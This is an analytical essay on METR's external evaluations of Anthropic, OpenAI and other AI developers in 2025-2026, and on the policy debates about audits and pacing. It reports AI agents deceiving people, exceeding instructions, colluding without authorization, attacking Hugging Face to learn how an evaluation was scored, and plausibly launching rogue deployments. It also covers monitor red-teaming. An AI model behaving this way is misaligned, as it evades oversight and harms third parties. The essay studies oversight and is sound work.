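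Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its sabotage risk report, then answered further questions in writing and in conversation. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that both Anthropic's report and METR's review were revised during this process. The change was modest and affected how Anthropic argued its case more than how it handled the models.

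Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to METR (2026), its reviewers received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They also had their own measurements of the model and preliminary results from unreleased tests, so they did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's evidence. METR reviewed the versions of February 11 and March 3 and thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

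Checking a written argument suits a small evaluator like METR, which can't repeat all of a company's experiments but can ask whether the results support the conclusion and what the company left out. The drawback is that the company chooses the argument and most of the evidence, and decides when to ask for a review.

### The May 2026 review

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made Risk Reports compulsory, and METR reviewed a section of the first one. In that section, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In a review published on May 8, METR agreed with this conclusion but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

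Many of the problems were in a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing response as negative.

A hypothetical survey shows why these faults matter. Suppose a company picks ten employees at random and asks whether a model could do a colleague's job. If all ten say no, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of its staff would say yes (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). If nine say no and one leaves the question blank, counting the blank as a "no" hides the only answer that might have been "yes". Staff may also misjudge what the model can do, and asking everyone would not correct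 that error.

More importantly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation, when AI could considerably speed up AI research well before it replaced the researchers. More capable models would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. A survey correctly showing that no model had replaced an employee would not rule out this danger.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original Risk Report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. That evidence supports the conclusion, but it was not available until after Anthropic released the model. If Opus 4.6 had been more dangerous, the public would also have found out only after the release.

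METR published two versions of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The original, which METR recommended reading, covers the Risk Report as Anthropic first provided it. The second accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Even with those changes, METR judged the section's conclusion inadequately supported.

METR also recommended a larger and better survey, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress. Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, included leading indicators and an estimate of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's criticism may have contributed to this, but Anthropic already needed such an estimate because, since April, its policy had partly defined a "highly capable" model by whether it doubled the rate of AI progress.

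### A risk report on four companies

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR conducted its industry-wide assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

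The assessment covered companies, not individual releases, so METR could repeat it periodically without waiting for a new release. No company's framework required it. METR designed the process and had to persuade each company to take part.

METR organized its evidence around means, motive and opportunity:

- For means, it used four of its own benchmarks and two others, plus eight open-ended tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was cheap to check. They did markedly worse at strategic judgement and stealth.
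- For motive, METR collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. Agents routinely did this to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- For opportunity, it looked at the companies' monitoring, which had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

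Some of the monitoring evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI agent to test some of the company's monitoring and security systems. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, but METR still thought it would be very hard for the models of the time to defeat the monitors. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately, which suggests that at least some people at the company wanted outsiders to find its weaknesses.

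METR's main conclusion was that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR also judged that the agents could not keep such a deployment running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down, or hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months.

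The four companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. A company could also redact or anonymize information about itself, and METR noted this publicly only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

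METR openly acknowledged what it gave up to get this access. It wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, so it objected to relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies on safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. One reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

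The apparent bargaining limited what METR's report could achieve. Comparing the four companies would probably have put the most pressure on them, because none wants customers or legislators to see it as the least careful. By avoiding comparisons, METR got a more complete picture of the industry but lost some ability to change any single company's behaviour.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, two months after METR published this warning, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another without authorization, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the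 evaluation was scored.

The incident resembled what METR had said was plausible, which is good evidence that METR had judged the danger well. It is also evidence that an accurate warning may not be enough. OpenAI had taken part in the spring assessment and had known its conclusion since at least May, but its precautions still failed in July. METR had not predicted this particular failure, and its report did not oblige OpenAI to act.

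Investigating an incident requires different access from testing before release. Investigators need records of what happened, but the company holds those records and could choose which ones to share. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR examined thousands of logs on laptops that the company supplied. In July METR had published a list of the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access this might require, and how investigators should share their findings. METR did not present its work as exhaustive, as the word "brief" in the report's title indicates.

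OpenAI changed some of its practices in the following months. In September, after identifying six more incidents, it proposed a plan for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had reasons to do both even without METR's report, because the break-in had drawn attention from the press and politicians. METR's effect on what outsiders knew is clearer. When its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on September 30, he could draw on METR's own investigation instead of relying only on OpenAI's account.

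METR had its own security problems that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information. But a developer deciding how much to show an evaluator has to consider the risk of a leak, which grows as METR learns more about several competitors.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

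On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, following a pledge by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a voluntary accord with the White House. Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

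Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators could see that information and publish their reasoning and conclusions. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was discussing similar work with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic also had a financial interest in appearing safe. IT之家 reported that it was preparing to go public at a valuation above $2 trillion and had devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety measures.

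Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's publications but could still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR could publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thought they were justified, as long as it did not reveal the redacted material.

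METR had published its own terms for risk assessments the day before. Under these terms, it may disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Such disclosure protects readers from being deceived by a text that looks complete after a company has removed the worst evidence, though they still can't see what was removed.

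Access also has to be useful to the people who get it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, thought evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered too. Embedded work is hard to repeat, because another group could check METR's conclusions only if Anthropic also gave it access.

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had done under older terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

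### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

METR published the first results of the closer arrangement on November 5. Its staff had been at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, starting two months before the public announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 27 person-weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

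METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relied heavily on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depended a good deal on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

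METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current increase, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) noted that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. He added that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

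These figures matter for Anthropic's policy, under which whether a model counts as highly capable depends partly on whether AI doubles the rate of progress the company would expect without it. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and 80% of the increase comes from AI. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If progress were three times as fast, with the same share of the increase coming from AI, the factor would be about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). By this rough arithmetic, METR's range of uncertainty includes values on both sides of the twofold threshold, and crossing it could trigger outside review and, in some circumstances, a delay.

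In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the central estimate in that version was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic had added that an overall figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

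In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. Readers of the public Risk Report would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold might have been crossed. The report and the threshold both came from Anthropic's policy, and METR's access allowed it to challenge how the company applied them.

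The policy did not, however, lead to an outside review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not, and urged the Trust to do so next time. METR's reviews of the report came instead from its voluntary arrangements with the company.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's AI R&D. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help its competitors, but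 the same account would help readers check METR's conclusions. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The terms under which METR published its findings did not always predict how much readers could see:

| Work | Could the developer stop publication? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Yes, METR had no right to disclose its findings | Not applicable |
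| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, though a company could withdraw partway through | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Yes | None, although Anthropic could redact anything |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | No, under the terms announced in October | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the first review, when it had a complete veto, but redacted a great deal from the second, after it had given up the veto. This is probably because the first review used one document and the second used commercially sensitive data. Closer access will probably lead to more redactions, because evaluators will see more of what a company wants to keep from its competitors. In this case Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow categories it described in October.

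Most press reports focused on the conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed it to "an independent monitoring group". When METR can't show its evidence, the public has to rely on its independence.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Critics had been questioning METR's independence since September. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR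 pointed out that it takes no money from frontier developers.

The spokesperson addressed whether Christiano was on the board during the investigation, but the answer doesn't settle whether he was already discussing the position or whether anyone involved expected him to get it. Nothing suggests that this influenced the findings, which were embarrassing to OpenAI, but an evaluator whose readers cannot check its evidence should probably avoid such situations.

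AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, and METR has benefited from it. Its founder and a senior economist it hired in 2025 both came from OpenAI. Their inside knowledge allows METR to notice when a company's survey is weak or its benchmark is misleading. An evaluator without such connections might be more independent but also much easier to fool.

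SE Gyges made the most thorough case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), concluding that it is not, for several reasons. The first is the personal relationships that METR had disclosed. Some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from an audit, and suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

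Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR reduces conflicts where possible and discloses any that remain in the relevant report. The professional rules Gyges had in mind forbid certain conflicts outright. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a finding, but it is a weak remedy here because they can't check the finding against the redacted evidence.

The second objection is that METR is too small. Gyges counted about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, compared with thousands at Anthropic. The November assessment supports this. METR could study one question at one company with two and a half full-time people, but it could not have monitored everything Anthropic was doing. More money will help, though METR still has to find people who are qualified and sufficiently independent.

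Gyges's financial argument is less convincing. METR accepts free tokens, the product the companies sell, which Gyges valued at millions of dollars. This makes METR somewhat dependent on the companies, though not for its staff's salaries. Gyges also traced a $10 million grant from a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admitted having no proof that the money was intended for METR from the start.

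The last objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. Gyges considered this seriously misleading, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, and the regulator has legal authority. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Henry Papadatos, the executive director of SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but depended on their goodwill, which he did not think was enough.

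METR's published work gives mixed evidence on whether these ties have made it lenient. It criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May, contradicted the company on the early warning threshold in November, and reported the redactions prominently. A captured evaluator would hardly have done all of this. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement in each of its reviews of sabotage and automated research, though this may be because the risks were low. It also admits that it was careful with companies' feelings in the Frontier Risk Report. Its independence will be better tested when it thinks a company is wrong about the overall risk and the company wants to release the model anyway.

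Critics of evaluation also argue that no outside test has blocked or postponed a model, and none of METR's published reviews from these years records such a case. METR's work led Anthropic to revise documents and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a list of weaknesses in their monitoring. These results are easier to trace to METR than a company's adoption of a policy, but they burden the companies much less than a delayed release would. If METR ever recommends a delay, Anthropic can't prevent it from publishing the recommendation, but Anthropic has not promised to follow it.

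## Autumn 2026: new pledges and the contest over who writes the standards

Less than seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were getting better at building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

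METR had described a similar danger in 2023, when it asked companies to set a limit for models that could copy themselves. Anthropic adopted such a limit in its first policy but weakened it in 2024. When Amodei described how the agents had behaved, he linked to METR's investigation. He would have known about the break-in anyway, but METR gave him an account that did not come from OpenAI.

### What Amodei asked for and what Anthropic adopted

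Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult and to need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

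Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, access, and not to any particular speed. It asked governments to require access of other companies too. Amodei reasonably considered access the key to verifying any later promise to slow down, but no such promise existed yet.

Amodei also distinguished pacing from halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In his view, current models could teach them a great deal, so even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. Suppose models are one year from some critical capability at the present pace, and this pace is twice the earlier one, as METR later estimated for Anthropic's models on well-specified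 tasks. Returning to the earlier pace would make it two years, giving researchers an extra year without a halt in training.

METR's 2023 proposal called for a response when a test showed that a model had a named capability. In Amodei's plan, the response depends on whether safety work is keeping up with capabilities. This avoids the problem Karnofsky described at Anthropic, where nobody could show whether a model had crossed a threshold. But "adequate time" gives an evaluator much less to enforce. If embedded evaluators thought a company needed three more months of alignment work and its managers thought one was enough, nothing in Amodei's first step would settle the dispute in the evaluators' favour.

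Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Their responses weaken the argument Anthropic's staff had made in February that competitors would exploit any restraint, though approving of an essay does not commit a company to anything. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Amodei had said that one merit of coordinated pacing was that developers would not lose commercial advantage. That makes an agreement easier to reach, but limits designed by the leading companies could also protect their lead.

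### The November sequel

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Amodei proposed speed limits on this process, whereas METR had suggested in 2023 that a company might have to pause indefinitely before its models could automate AI research, because no existing protection would be adequate.

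He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. Until it does, Anthropic can presumably change them as easily as it changed its earlier policy.

Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from the technology, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is phrased as an if-then commitment, but no test can show whether the condition is met, because it depends on what Anthropic believes. Habryka had complained in February that the old pause commitment turned out to depend on much the same thing.

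Amodei also describes in the essay how safety practices spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a practice can reach other developers without a law or persuasion from an evaluator. But recruits can only respond to what they can see, and a badge and a desk for outside evaluators are probably easier to notice than a well-chosen capability threshold. Competitors that become interested may also adopt only the visible part.

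### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

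OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably did not decide this. Its 2025 version bases thresholds on what a model can do in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, whereas the reported failures concern how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. Jain's explanation fits a separate internal alignment standard better than a capability threshold. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It's unclear whether those requirements already applied when OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra or whether the company tightened them partly because of what it found.

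OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the decision. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, a release that led to another incident would have done the company serious legal and reputational damage. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a new flagship for perhaps a month longer than planned. This is a modest sacrifice, but in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly held back a finished model under its framework, because both had their safeguards ready in time.

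There is no sign that an evaluator took part in the decision. METR's list of publications includes pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but none of GPT-6.1 Astra. METR's August investigation may have made OpenAI's managers less tolerant of models that exceed their instructions, but the break-in itself would have done that too.

Ajeya Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had also each reported slowing down reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) to improve safety. Unlike most framework revisions, these are changes in conduct. But outsiders have no agreed measure of how much either company slowed down, and they can't compare the standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed with the one its successor passed.

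### The White House accord

On September 29, the day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have frontier safety frameworks, did not sign. The accord is voluntary and contains four commitments: an internal safety team, technical controls on models, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess those controls, and an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the company's response.

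The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
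| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The order is odd, because each company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would check. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be almost no compliance to review. Stan also noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The early dates do at least require companies to start, and an auditor hired before the standards exist might influence them.

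The controls are supposed to monitor alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," as the White House put it (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That phrase fairly describes what went wrong in July. The accord therefore responds to an incident, while METR's proposal tried to specify responses to capabilities that no model yet had.

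| | METR's proposal, 2023 | Amodei's pacing plan, 2026 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must act | A test shows a named dangerous capability | Safety work needs more time, by no stated measure | Its own team or an assessor identifies a risk |
| What it does | Strengthens its protections or pauses | Develops models more slowly | Addresses the risk, with a board committee watching |
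| Who checks | Outsiders, by a method the company specifies | Evaluators working inside the company | An auditor or evaluator the company hires |

Under the accord, a company can find a risk, record its response and release the model, as long as its own board committee is satisfied. The accord still calls for more checking than METR did in 2023, and it covers SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI had removed a promise of outside testing from its framework the year before.

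### Who sets the standards and who may audit

The White House described the standards due in January as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". It named no outside body to draft them, so each company seems to be writing its own, as with the frontier safety frameworks, while the task force sets the timetable. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and the director of the White House science office also attended the December meeting.

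The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is an expert body that could write common standards. It is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request. If CAISSI wrote the standards, companies and the public might reasonably wonder whether they reflected technical evidence or the wishes of the administration that negotiated the accord.

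The accord also does not define who may be an auditor. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a critical gap, because the accord does not say what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest either. A company could keep its promise by giving a team of specialists months of access to its unreleased models, or by paying a firm for two weeks to confirm that it has a safety team and a monitoring system.

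Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits of this kind, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do them, but her requests are sensible. She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before the work starts, publish their methods, and report what they left out as well as what they found. She also wants someone independent to check the quality of the audits, and she wants audits to stay affordable for smaller developers.

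She thinks the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how someone might attack them, and professional auditors, who know how to examine a company's controls and records. The AICPA, a professional body for accountants, has joined the certifier AIUC to offer a service that combines the two, with new tests of AI agents every quarter. This approach is plausible for ordinary business software, but quarterly tests may not be enough for a developer whose internal models improve every few weeks.

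Desai thinks an auditor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls it is checking. This concern also applies to evaluators that write rules. METR has written a sample framework for developers to copy and advised G42 on its framework, so by this standard METR would need at least to disclose that work before auditing a company that had used it. Influence over the rules may therefore make an evaluator a less convincing auditor of them. The conflict is milder than a commercial one because METR does not earn fees from developers, but an author may still be slow to notice a fault in its own design.

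Because METR refuses company money, it can't be "hired" in the usual sense, though the accord seems to leave room for unpaid evaluators, and Anthropic already gives METR the kind of access an auditor would want. Commercial firms could supply many more staff, but they would depend on the developer for the fee and perhaps for the next contract, and disclosure only partly reduces that pressure.

### How METR's requests changed

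In October 2026 METR published *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks*. It is about what the public should know, and it concentrates on the danger that people lose control of AI systems. METR's 2023 proposal was mainly about what developers should do once their models became dangerous, and it covered misuse as well as loss of control.

METR had been moving in this direction since at least June 2025, when it published its views on what companies should share about the risks from their models. In May 2026, after reviewing four companies' internal systems, METR wrote that the whole industry should adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from developers' own use of AI, and tentatively planned another round for late in the year. On October 6, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure,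 because the systems may start covering up evidence of misbehaviour. Anyone who hopes to inform the public with this evidence needs it to be reliable.

These requests are less demanding than those of 2023 in one way, because a company can publish bad news about a model and still release it. But a periodic assessment requires a company to open internal models and records to outsiders who may embarrass it. The 2023 proposal did not, since a company could write a responsible scaling policy without giving METR any access. The new requests also call for a smaller sacrifice now instead of a large one at some future date, which gives a company fewer chances to sign first and reconsider later.

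The newer approach also doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right threshold years ahead. But it does depend on somebody acting on the information, and METR has no power to make anyone act, though legislators do. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that it was important for policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed from AI systems.

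### Cotra's case for evidence before audits

Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, thought the discussion of auditors and verification should have started with the claims to be audited. An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false. In her view, AI companies' claims about loss of control are too general for that, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

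The science is also immature. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or taught it to do well on the benchmark. Nobody has a settled method for assessing whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI may suddenly start improving itself.

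She expects that reducing the risk durably will probably require technical standards that apply to every company worldwide. People can't sensibly write those standards before they agree on how large the risk currently is, what companies are doing about it, and whether those efforts work. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first. Investigators would form hypotheses about a danger and look for inventive ways to test them, as scientists do, instead of checking a company's safety argument line by line.

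She also wants them to publish as much of this evidence as they can, so that other developers could learn about a safety method in enough detail to try it themselves. Private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward, and Cotra says attempts at them have proved very difficult. Companies therefore mostly learn from one another's public documents, which are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

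Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than employees from rapid progress, so they would probably favour different trade-offs between safety and speed. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators. If METR publishes only its verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Publishing the evidence would answer some of the criticism of METR's independence better than another disclosure of its staff's friendships, because readers who can see the evidence have less need to trust METR.

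Cotra admitted that complete openness is impossible. The Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods, but the investigators did not publish their prompts or code. She still thought they came fairly close to her ideal, since a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of that ideal because of Anthropic's redactions.

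Desai and Cotra disagree less than they may seem to. An auditor can check today whether a company's monitoring system runs on every internal agent, whether anyone reads the alerts, and whether the company kept its promises about both. Such audits would be useful, and the accord's deadlines may lead to some. Cotra's objection applies to the further conclusion that a company with these controls is safe. No auditor can certify that until someone finds out how often such controls fail against a model trying to evade them.

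### Whether companies will produce the evidence without a rule

Cotra thinks companies should publish more, but an obvious objection is that they won't do so on their own, because most of the disadvantages fall on the company that publishes. It gives journalists and plaintiffs a list of its failures, while a secretive competitor looks safer by comparison. Competitors also benefit if they can copy its methods. Cotra considers this a good thing for safety methods, but Anthropic cited a similar possibility, that confidential details might speed up other developers, as its reason for the redactions in November. A single document can easily contain both safety methods and details of that kind, and the company usually decides which is which.

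Karpf's general view of technology supports the reply. He thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation matters because it changes which uses are profitable. On this view, Cotra has the order backwards, and a rule would have to come first, because only a rule makes revealing problems more profitable for a company than hiding them.

The best evidence for this comes from the chemical industry. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law made every large plant report its toxic emissions, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. If the government had waited for companies to volunteer comparable figures, the study would probably have been impossible, and the programme might have kept its good reputation for longer.

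In Cotra's defence, a rule written too early can require the wrong evidence. Anthropic's first policy included sample tasks and a safety margin, and the company dropped both after about thirteen months. A law that had copied either would have been harder to correct, and companies would have kept producing the required numbers after researchers had stopped learning anything from them. Cotra does want enforceable standards in the end.

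But a law can require evidence without setting an acceptable level of risk. The emissions law required plants to report what they released, and King and Lenox later worked out what counted as good performance. An equivalent for AI might require developers to report, in a common format, every serious case in which an agent exceeded its instructions, including during internal use and tests, before anyone agreed on how many such cases were tolerable. Californian and European rules already require developers to give regulators some information about risk, and Amodei listed risk assessments first among his proposals for legislation.

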